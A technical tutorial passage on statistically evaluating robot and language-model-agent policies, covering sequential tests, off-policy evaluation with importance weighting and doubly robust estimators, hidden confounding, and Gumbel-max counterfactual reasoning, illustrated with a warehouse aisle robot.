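Most people look at the results before a 738-run comparison is finished. Looking is harmless, but if the test assumes a fixed number of runs, using the results to decide when to stop raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a tester applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each tenth of the data, stopping at the first significant result. The tester will declare a difference about 19% of the time. Adding runs to a comparison that just missed significance also raises the false-alarm rate. An unplanned total, such as 57 runs, is a warning sign that the results determined when the tester stopped.

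Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester check the results after every run. Suppose a manager requires a robot to have a probability of at least 0.8 of a clean run. No test can reliably separate 0.801 from 0.799, so the manager first picks two limits, say 0.85 and 0.75. Between them is the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. The manager also sets two error rates, α and β, to 5% each. α is the chance of failing a robot whose true probability is 0.85 or more, and β is the chance of passing one whose true probability is 0.75 or less.

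The test keeps a single number, which starts at 1 and measures how much better 0.75 explains the results than 0.85 does:

- A clean run multiplies it by 0.75/0.85 ≈ 0.882.
- A run with a bump multiplies it by 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.667.
- If it falls to β/(1 − α) = 1/19 or below, the robot passes.
- If it rises to (1 − β)/α = 19 or above, the robot fails.

The test ends with a pass after 24 clean runs in a row, since 0.882²⁴ is just under 1/19. It ends with a failure after six bad runs in a row, and one bad run cancels about four clean ones. On average the test takes roughly 60 runs for both the fast robot, which should fail, and the slow one, which should pass. A fixed-size test with the same limits and error rates would take about 170. The saving shrinks when the true probability is close to 0.8, where the test takes roughly 140 runs on average and can take many more.

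Kazemi and colleagues use this test to check PCFTL formulas by sampling. On four small grid-world tasks, they never needed more than 125 runs to reach a verdict. These were easy comparisons, though, because one policy had 10 million training steps and the other only 200. To test differences between the policies, they couple the two and apply a version of the test based on the spread of the paired results. That version fails if every pair has the same result, because the spread is then zero. With the coupled aisle robots, the first six pairs all tie about 36% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues therefore run a separate test for whether the two policies always get the same outcome.

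### Sequential tests for two robot policies

Wald's test compares one policy with a fixed standard. Comparing two policies is harder because neither success rate is known. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP for this case. It is meant for trials on real robots, where somebody has to reset the scene after every trial and 10 to 60 trials per policy is typical.

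The tester chooses a false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials. The evidence at any point is each policy's number of successes and the number of trials so far. Before the experiment, a program goes through every combination of these numbers and marks the ones at which to stop and declare a winner. False alarms are most likely when the two policies are equally good, so the program only has to control the risk for a range of equal success rates. It spreads the permitted risk evenly over the trials and, at each trial, marks as many stopping points as it can without exceeding the risk permitted so far.

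Snyder and colleagues tried STEP on recorded trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for the real robots and 1% for each simulated task:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy until STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23, of 50 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13, of 50 |
| Carrot on plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | no decision after 100 |
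| Carrot on plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | no decision after 100 |
| Spoon on towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36, of 500 |
| Eggplant in basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131, of 500 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3.0% | 225, of 500 |

The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials, which made little difference. On the three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two older sequential tests. When the same team ran a standard fixed-size test after every trial, the test's false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 5%.

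In the carrot comparisons, "no decision" means that the policies could be equal or far apart. One policy succeeded in 59 of 100 trials and the other in 68, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 22 percentage points. Snyder and colleagues calculate that confirming gaps of this size would take up to about 500 trials, roughly ten times the usual number.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with evidence of 1 and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

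1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 fixed before each pair. The test stops when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The paper's theorem words this as the chance that the new policy is no better given that the test favoured it, which is a different quantity and doesn't follow.

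The argument concerns only the average difference within a pair, so it also applies to coupled runs. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the coupled aisle robots need eight pairs in which only the slow robot is clean, which takes about 51 pairs on average, compared with about 80 pairs for independent robots.

On five simulated tasks with a limit of 2,000 runs, STEP used 1,280 runs with success-or-failure scores and N-SCORE used 598 with partial credit. But much of that reduction comes from switching the outcome to partial credit, and a policy can complete more subtasks on average while finishing the whole task less often.

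### Searching for the nearest safe policy

If you don't have an intervention policy yet, you can find one by searching for the smallest change to the current policy that is sufficient. In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues search for the policy closest to the current one that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. Despite the word "counterfactual" in the title, their method compares policies forward in time and involves no inference from a recorded run.

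Their example is an impatient loan applicant whose chance of rejection is 0.411. One application in 20 contains a mistake, after which this applicant always ends up quitting. Half of the others come back for rework. There the applicant quits with probability 0.7, and a reworked application still fails with probability 0.2. So the risk is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411

The search brings the risk below 0.2 by changing a single decision. It lowers the probability that the applicant quits at the rework stage from 0.7 to 0.14, which reduces the risk to 0.198.

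"Closest" can mean changing the fewest states, making the smallest average change, or keeping the largest single change small. Kobialka and colleagues add the three measures together. For the aisle robot, the measures favor different policies. The fast robot could lower its risk of a bump to 0.2 by driving slowly about 47% of the time in every aisle, or by changing only two aisles and driving slowly there about 71% of the time.

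The search is a hard optimization problem because it multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown risks. On two models built from a bank's loan application records, it took about a second on average and never more than about five seconds. On the largest of the much larger models of Spotify listening sessions, 300 of 1,100 searches timed out, and the rest were either trivial or impossible. The method also assumes that the bank doesn't respond to the applicant's new behaviour. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) presents a related backward-looking method that limits how many actions can change in a recorded run.

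### Rare outcomes

The fast robot bumps something in all three aisles with probability 0.001. There is a 48% chance that this never happens in 738 runs. In that case, the estimate is zero, and the normal approximation wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. It is better to conclude instead that an event that never occurs in n runs probably has a probability below 3/n, which is 0.004 here. Estimating 0.001 to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 runs.

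Exact calculation avoids the problem if the model is small enough. Otherwise, importance sampling simulates the rare event more often than it would really happen, then weights the runs to correct for this. If we simulate the fast robot with a risk of 0.5 per aisle instead of the real 0.1, three bumps occur in one run in eight, and each such run counts as (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008 of a run. The average is still 0.001, but the same precision takes only about 2,700 runs. A poor choice of simulated risks can make the estimate worse, usually because a handful of runs have most of the total weight.

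### One training run per policy

Thousands of test runs can show that one trained policy beats another, but not that its training method is better, because training is random and a second attempt might reverse the order. The sample size for a claim about methods is the number of training runs. Sharma accordingly treats each seed as one observation, since the seed governs the training as well as the test. An operator choosing between two finished policies doesn't have this problem. A very narrow margin of error on a claim about methods is a warning sign when each method has only one trained policy.

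### When the simulator is wrong

More runs reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in the simulator. How much those errors matter depends on where they are. If the simulator adds 0.02 to the risk at both speeds, the clean-run probabilities fall to 0.681 and 0.831, each about 0.05 too low, but the estimated effect is 0.149, close to the true 0.156.

Now suppose the simulator is right about fast driving but wrong about slow driving. People step out in front of the slow robot, so its real risk is 0.12 per aisle. The simulated gain is still 0.156, but slowing down actually lowers the chance of a clean run from 0.729 to 0.681. Checking the simulator against the robot's records wouldn't reveal that it has the sign of the effect wrong, because the records come from the nominal policy, which never drives slowly.

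Robotics researchers have found cases of the harmless kind. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator built from real scenes underestimated success rates but ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network that generates what the robot's camera would see next. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched their real-world ranking, and the agreement improved with more trials.

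A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies is limited evidence that a simulator compares policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, which is when a comparison is most needed. *SimFoundry* (2026) also reports a measure of ranking mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across policies. A perfect score shows that the simulator ordered the tested policies correctly, but not that it estimated the size of the differences between them correctly.

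A few real runs of the intervention policy are the most direct check. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, match each real trial with a simulated copy and use the discrepancy as a correction:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the matched trials

Suppose the simulator estimates the slow robot's probability of a clean run at 0.885, but in 50 matched trials it predicts 44 clean runs and only 34 occur. The correction is −0.20, which lowers the estimate to 0.685. The margin of error is still at least 0.11 either way because the correction rests on 50 trials. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials with this approach, though they also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their method estimates one policy at a time. A comparison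 needs a separate correction for each policy, since the simulator may be wrong about only one of them.

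## Comparing policies forward in time from records of the nominal policy

Often nobody has a simulator they trust, and running the intervention policy for real is expensive or risky. Off-policy evaluation uses records of the nominal policy to estimate how probable an outcome would be under an intervention policy that nobody has run. Papers on off-policy evaluation usually call the nominal policy the behavior policy and the intervention policy the target or evaluation policy.

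If the aisle robot always drives fast, its records contain no slow crossings. They fit any risk for slow driving from 0 to 1 equally well, and more runs of the same policy wouldn't help. The records are useful only if they have overlap, meaning the nominal policy sometimes takes each action the intervention policy would take.

Suppose a technician changes the nominal policy so that the robot chooses to drive slowly at random one time in five, separately at each aisle. Counting clean runs in the new records gives the nominal policy's probability of success, which is 0.912³ ≈ 0.759. It is harder to estimate the probability of success for always driving slowly, which is 0.885.

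### Weighting the recorded runs

The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of terms: the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. Changing the policy changes only the first kind. If we divide a run's probability under the intervention policy by its probability under the nominal policy, the environment's terms cancel, which leaves

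weight = product over steps of (intervention policy's probability of the action ÷ nominal policy's probability of the action)

The outcome's probability under the intervention policy is therefore the average of each run's weight times its 0-or-1 score, taken over runs of the nominal policy. This method is called importance weighting, and we can use it without knowing how likely bumps are.

A run that is slow throughout has weight (1 ÷ 0.2)³ = 125, and any run with a fast crossing has weight 0. Only about 8 runs in 1,000 are slow throughout. If 7 of those 8 are clean, the estimate is 7 × 125 / 1,000 = 0.875, which is close to the truth, but getting this close takes some luck. Each clean slow run adds 0.125 to the estimate, so nine of them give an impossible probability of 1.125. About 28% of sets of 1,000 runs contain nine or more clean slow runs.

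The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, so the estimate can't exceed 1. For the robot, the estimate is the share of the all-slow runs that were clean. It is slightly biased in general, but the bias disappears as more runs are recorded.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a further improvement, which weights each event only by the decisions made up to that point. We can score a run as 1 minus a penalty for its first bump. A bump on a slow crossing of aisle one then has weight 5, whatever speeds the robot chose later, so more records contribute.

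The model-based approach estimates an MDP from the records and calculates the answer from that, without using weights. A thousand runs contain about 600 slow crossings, and the approach uses all of them to estimate the risk of crossing slowly, including those in runs that were otherwise fast.

The doubly robust form starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. Working backwards from the end of each run, it computes at every aisle

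estimate = model's prediction for the new policy + ratio × (estimate from the next aisle on − model's prediction for the action taken)

Here the ratio is 5 for a slow crossing and 0 for a fast one. The correction removes the model's errors on average if the ratios are right and the model was fitted to other runs. If the ratios are also estimated, the method still works with enough data when either the ratios or the model is right, which is why it is called doubly robust.

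| Method | Standard error from 1,000 runs | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.33 | overlap and correct action probabilities |
| Weighted form | 0.11 | the same, and enough runs for the bias to be small |
| Step-by-step weights, first bump as penalty | 0.076 | overlap and correct action probabilities |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 0.074 | overlap, and correct action probabilities or a correct model |
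| Model-based | 0.022 | a correct model |

The model-based estimate is the most precise because it makes the strongest assumptions. Suppose a robot is still braking after a fast crossing, so that its next slow crossing has a risk of 0.08 instead of 0.04. Four-fifths of the slow crossings in aisles two and three follow a fast one. A model that leaves out the previous speed would estimate the risk of a slow crossing in those aisles at 0.072 and the chance of a clean all-slow run at 0.827. Importance weighting is still correct on average in this case, because it uses only runs that were slow throughout.

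Jiang and Li proved that this gap in precision is unavoidable when the state is the whole history, so that different histories can't be pooled. In that case, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model. For the robot, that limit is the 0.074 in the table. In their tests, the doubly robust form usually had smaller errors than weighting, though weighting sometimes did as well on a sailing problem.

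### Long runs

The weights grow exponentially with the number of decisions:

| Aisles | Weight of an all-slow run | All-slow runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 320 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.1 |
| 15 | 31 billion | 0.00003 |

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of runs of the intervention policy itself that would be equally informative:

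effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Eight runs of weight 125 give 1,000² ÷ (8 × 125²) = 8. Under a less drastic intervention policy, where the robot tosses a fair coin for its speed, each slow crossing would have ratio 2.5 and each fast one 0.625, so 1,000 three-aisle records would be worth about 262 runs. Over ten aisles, 1,000 records would be worth only about 12.

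Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that this formula is a loose approximation. It ignores the outcome, so the same weights can be adequate for one outcome and useless for another. Its value also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

The effective sample size can miss a failure of overlap. Suppose the nominal policy takes a shortcut once in 10,000 runs and the intervention policy would take it 30% of the time. A thousand records of the nominal policy probably contain no shortcut. If so, every run has a weight of about 0.7, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the records contain nothing about 30% of what the intervention policy would do. The average weight reveals the problem, because it is about 0.7 when it should be close to 1.

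Some methods avoid multiplying the ratios together. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) estimates how often the new policy would visit each state at each step and weights the records by that estimate, so its error grows only polynomially with the length of the run. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) shows that if the environment follows the same rules at every step, one sufficiently long run can be enough to evaluate the new policy. Both methods depend on different histories leading to the same state.

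### When the nominal policy has unrecorded reasons

So far the robot has chosen its speed at random. The older records come from the human driver, who slowed down mainly in crowded aisles. These records have hidden confounding, which means an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome.

Suppose half the aisles are crowded, independently of one another, and nobody records which. The bump risks are:

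| | Crowded | Clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Fast | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Slow driving is safer in both kinds of aisle. But if the driver slows down only in crowded aisles, slow crossings in the records have a bump rate of 0.08 and fast ones 0.01, so slow driving looks eight times as risky. Over three aisles, the estimated chance of no bumps is 0.92³ ≈ 0.779 for slow driving and 0.99³ ≈ 0.970 for fast. The estimated effect of slowing down on this chance is therefore −0.19, but the true effect is +0.156.

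Overlap looks excellent here because the driver takes each speed half the time. But recording crowding from now on wouldn't fix the problem, because this driver never goes slowly in a clear aisle. A less consistent driver, who slows down in four-fifths of crowded aisles and one-fifth of clear ones, would also leave misleading totals (0.064 for slow and 0.046 for fast). In that case, though, anyone who knew which aisles were crowded could compare the speeds within each kind of aisle and recover 0.04 for slow and 0.10 for fast.

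All the estimators above therefore need the choice of action, given the recorded history, to be unrelated to how each possible action would turn out. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition sequential ignorability. A program that chooses at random with logged probabilities satisfies it by design. Human decisions often don't, and Namkoong and colleagues point out that automated systems in technology companies can also depend on information that nobody logs.

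If we can't rule out a hidden factor, we can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the approach that Namkoong and colleagues extend, a number Γ limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of choosing one action over another. With Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice, and with Γ = 2 it can at most double the odds.

For the driver's records, we know the slow risk in the half of the aisles where the driver went slowly, but not what it would have been in the other half. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) gives formulas for the extremes. If p is the recorded risk, the unknown one lies between

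p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp ÷ (Γp + 1 − p)

Averaging the known and unknown halves gives these ranges for one crossing:

| Γ | Slow risk | Fast risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.061 to 0.114 | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.049 to 0.192 | 0.006 to 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.044 to 0.273 | 0.006 to 0.051 |
| no limit | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.505 |

The ranges first meet at a Γ of about 8.6. An analyst who considered a fivefold change in the odds a generous allowance would wrongly conclude that slow driving is definitely worse. In this warehouse, crowding completely determines the driver's choice, so no finite Γ is large enough. The reliability of the bounds depends on the choice of Γ, which has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests checking a closely related parameter against outside evidence where available,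 such as the random assignment of eligibility in a job-training study.

Confounding at every step is much worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin flip alone determines success, and the actions have no effect. The coin flip also makes the decision-maker slightly more likely to choose action 1 in runs that will succeed. With Γ = 2, the decision-maker chooses it 59% of the time in those runs and 41% of the time in runs that will fail. After ten decisions, recorded runs that always took action 1 succeed 97% of the time, and those that never took it succeed 3% of the time.

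Useful bounds for long runs therefore need some restriction on the hidden factor. Namkoong and colleagues allow it to affect only one known decision, such as whether a doctor gives antibiotics on admission. In a simulated sepsis ward with a true Γ of 5, their bounds separated two treatment policies up to Γ = 5.6, while a simpler bound did so only up to 1.75. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) allows hidden factors at every step, provided they are drawn afresh each time, and finds that existing bounds become extremely wide if the factors persist. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, define the tightest bounds for endless runs, but computing these bounds is a hard optimization problem, so they use approximations.

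### Language-model agents

The older estimators can still work for a language model if the policy being changed has only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses 280 rated replies from a health coach with seven users. It compares rules for choosing a tool (search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed), eight possible actions in all, without changing the text generator. Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the nominal policy's probabilities from the logs, and they capped the weights at 50.

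Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlap. It also scored slightly lower on both tool outcomes and user satisfaction before Ozolcer and Bae applied their weights for different kinds of user, so the ranking depends on how they built the total. Users with low health literacy and high confidence did worse with constant tool use, but with seven users in four groups, this result justifies little more than further study. Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each reply separately and don't claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation.

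Weighting fails when the action is the text itself, because small differences between two models multiply into enormous ratios. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Text is also poorly suited to pooling histories. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes text generation as a tree in which every token opens a new branch, and Jiang and Li proved their limit for this structure.

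*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) measured these ratios on four benchmarks: question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. The two policies' probabilities for a single run differed by a factor of up to 66 million on the benchmark with the smallest differences and over 10¹⁵ on the one with the largest.

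The method, ADWM, replaces the weights with a learned simulator, or world model. An encoder turns each recorded observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learns to produce the next observation from the history and the latest action. An adapter translates the result into a form the new agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. Another component predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average over simulated runs.

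The training data came from 256 to 744 recorded runs per environment, none of them from the agent under evaluation. Liu and colleagues made each agent act at random 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time to get policies of varying quality. They then compared the estimated ranking of the five versions with their ranking in the real environment, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A sixth comparison pooled ten versions of two agents.

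| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted-Q evaluation (learns long-run values) | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method (model only) | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

For the older methods, Liu and colleagues followed the protocol of Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They also gave the weighting methods the nominal model's actual token probabilities, which users of commercial models often don't have. Weighted importance sampling matched or beat ADWM in three of the six comparisons, though Liu and colleagues attribute its good scores to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

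This is a fairly easy test. More random actions usually make an agent worse, so one could guess most of the order without any records. The test also compares only five versions, and the 95% interval for one household-task comparison runs from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated values.

The theory behind ADWM also has a gap, because its formula multiplies by the new policy's action probabilities without dividing by the nominal policy's. Liu and colleagues argue that with a perfect model of the recorded runs, the formula reproduces the new policy's runs exactly. But if the new policy has a robot choose its speed by tossing a fair coin, the formula gives the nominal policy's rate of one slow crossing in five instead of one in two.

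In practice ADWM takes its actions from the new agent, which avoids that error. But the formula also steers the simulated observations towards ones that suit the agent, even though, given the history and the action, the next real web page doesn't depend on which agent clicked. The steering improved the rankings in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it is another reason not to read the scores as probabilities.

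Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, deal with single replies. They assume that people have rated an old model's replies and that the new model's replies have no ratings. A group of small language models judges both sets. The estimate is

average judge score on the new replies + weighted average of (human score − judge score) on the old replies

This is much like correcting a simulator with matched real trials, except that the old replies must be weighted because they come from a different model. The method turns every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then chooses the weights that make the old replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible, so an old reply counts for more if it is close to what the new model tends to write. The method doesn't require either model's token probabilities.

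Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preference data, where the quantity to estimate was how often a model's replies beat those of other models. These are the average errors when the judges' scores were combined with learned weights:

| Model evaluated | OTROPE | Best older method | One large judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human replies, mixed | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.164 |
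| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.228 |

The older methods were importance sampling, the doubly robust form and two versions of the same correction without weights. OTROPE's errors varied a good deal between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.077 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An error of 0.10 is large if the two policies differ by only a few percentage points.

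The guarantee requires the old replies to cover every region of the embedding space that the new ones occupy, and the judges' errors to be similar for similar replies. The second condition could easily fail because, as Liu and colleagues note, two texts that differ only in a "not" can have nearly the same embedding. The guaranteed accuracy also improves slowly as ratings are added. If the replies vary in ten independent directions, halving the part of the guaranteed error that depends on human ratings takes about a thousand times as many ratings. OTROPE reduces the number of human ratings needed, but it still requires running the new model to get its replies. Xiang and colleagues leave conversations and multi-step agents to future work.

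### Checks to ask for

A reader should first check how often the nominal policy took the new policy's actions in the situations where the new policy would take them. An overall count isn't enough, as the driver's records show. If the estimate uses weights, the report should give their average, the effective sample size and any cap. For example, capping the robot's weights at 50 lowers the average importance-weighted estimate from 0.885 to 0.354, while making the estimate look more stable.

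None of those numbers reveal hidden confounding, but we can sometimes detect it by using the same records to estimate a policy whose results we already know. The driver's records imply that a robot that always drives fast has a 0.970 chance of a clean run. When the warehouse ran that policy, the real figure was 0.729. A discrepancy that large should rule out using the records for slow driving as well. A match would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the estimate for slow driving is right.

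A limited live trial tests the new policy directly. For the robot that slows down one time in five, 1,000 records are worth about 8 all-slow runs, so 50 live runs at slow speed are worth more than 6,000 records. Liu and colleagues propose ranking the candidates by offline estimates and saving live runs for the best ones, or for those hardest to tell apart. If even 50 slow runs are too many, the warehouse can have the robot choose slow at random now and then and log the probability each time. This provides overlap and prevents hidden reasons from influencing the choice.

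## Asking what a recorded run would have been under another policy

On Tuesday the robot drove fast and hit a pallet in the second of its three aisles, and the manager wants to know whether driving slowly would have prevented it. The interventional probability of 0.885 doesn't answer this, and neither does simulating the slow robot thousands of times, because every simulated run has new aisles. Kazemi and colleagues note that the problem is worst when the recorded run is unusual, because simulation will hardly ever reproduce its circumstances.

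Courts already deal with questions like this in medical malpractice cases. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that establishing fault means showing that the injury wouldn't have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

The method has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer from the recorded run what the noise was, or how probable its possible values are.
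2. Replace the policy and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute the run with the new policy and the inferred noise.

### Noise that we can solve for

The steps are easiest to follow when the run reveals the noise completely. Kazemi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a flat surface that obeys the equation

next position = position + move + noise

The robot starts at (0, 0). It is unsafe if its first coordinate is at least 1 and its second is at least 2.

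| Step | Recorded move | Recorded position after it | Noise | New move | New position after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.75) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1.3, 2.1) | (0.5, 0.35) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 1.4) |

The recorded run ends in the unsafe region. We find the noise at each step by subtracting the previous position and the recorded move from the position that followed. We then rerun the steps with the new policy's moves and the same noise, and the robot stays safe. We have to compute this run one step at a time because each move depends on the position the robot would have reached under the new policy, not the recorded one.

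The answer here is a definite yes rather than a probability. We can also use the same noise to test each change separately. With only the first move changed, the robot ends at (1.3, 1.6), and with only the third changed, it ends at (0.9, 1.9). Both positions are safe, so either change alone would have been enough.

### Noise that we can only narrow down

In an MDP with discrete states, many noise values can lead to the same next state, so we can't tell from a recorded transition which noise value occurred. Kazemi and colleagues show this with an unreliable light switch. Flipping the switch changes the light with probability 0.9, and doing nothing leaves the light as it is with probability 0.9. The nominal policy flips the switch when the light is off and does nothing when it is on.

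In the recorded run, the light is off, the agent flips the switch and the light comes on. The agent then does nothing and the light goes off, which had a probability of 0.1. If the policy had been to flip the switch every time, the first step would have been the same, because the state, action and noise would have been the same. For the second step, we know only that the noise was one of the values that turn the light off when the agent does nothing. To use this, we need an equation that turns noise into a next state, and an MDP doesn't supply one.

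Oberst and Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model for this purpose. It gives every possible next state a score,

score = ln(probability of the state) + g

and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs. Each g is an independent draw of Gumbel noise, which a computer gets by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u). The highest score falls on each state with exactly the probability the MDP gives it. Programmers had long used this as a way to draw random results. Oberst and Sontag's step was to treat it as the mechanism by which the result comes about, so that we can hold the noise fixed and change the probabilities.

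At the light's second step, "off" had probability 0.1 and "on" had probability 0.9. Since the light went off, the noise for "off" must have exceeded the noise for "on" by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. If the agent had flipped the switch, "off" would have had probability 0.9, and the light would have gone off unless the noise for "off" was more than 2.2 below the noise for "on". The noise for "off" was higher, so the light would certainly have gone off, even though flipping the switch normally turns it off with probability 0.9.

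If the light had behaved normally in the second step and stayed on, the counterfactual probability would instead be 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89. The recorded result would rule out noise that turns the light off whatever the agent does, which has probability 0.1. That leaves 0.9, of which 0.8 is the probability of noise that turns the light off after a flip.

We can do these calculations by hand when there are two possible results, but with more we usually sample from the posterior, the distribution of the noise given the record. Oberst and Sontag describe two ways to do this. The simpler, rejection sampling, draws fresh Gumbel noise and discards it unless it reproduces the recorded step. If that step had a probability of 0.001, this method discards about 999 of every 1,000 draws. The faster way uses the fact that, with Gumbel noise, the size of the winning score doesn't depend on which state wins. We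 can therefore draw the winning score first, assign it to the recorded state, and then draw the other scores on the condition that they stay below it. Subtracting the old log-probabilities from the scores gives the noise, and adding the new log-probabilities to that noise shows which state would have won.

### Counterfactual stability

The Gumbel-max model isn't the most obvious equation for the job. It would be simpler to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw one uniform number and see where it lands. Oberst and Sontag show what can go wrong with this, using four possible next states:

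| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Factor of change | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Suppose the record shows state 2, which means the uniform number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, numbers in that range give state 3, so by this method the other action would have led to state 3. This is hard to believe, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of state 2. Listing the states in a different order would also change the answer.

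Counterfactual stability excludes such answers. Suppose the record shows result i, and the change of action or policy moves the probabilities from p to p′. If

p′(i) ÷ p(i) ≥ p′(j) ÷ p(j)

then the result could not have been j instead. In other words, a different result is possible only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the recorded one. State 3 is therefore impossible in the example, and state 4 is possible. The Gumbel-max model always has this property. With the noise held fixed, each score changes only by the logarithm of its factor, so another state can overtake the recorded one only if its factor is larger. In the example, the model keeps state 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.23.

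Stability is an assumption about how the world works that cannot be tested with data. Other causal models fit the same MDP equally well, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* warns that relying only on the Gumbel-max model, as many papers do, can lead to invalid conclusions.

### Tuesday's bump

When there are only two possible results, stability implies an older condition called monotonicity. For the robot, monotonicity means that no aisle is safe to cross fast but dangerous to cross slowly. The bump equation used so far, in which the robot bumps something if U is below the risk at its speed, satisfies this condition.

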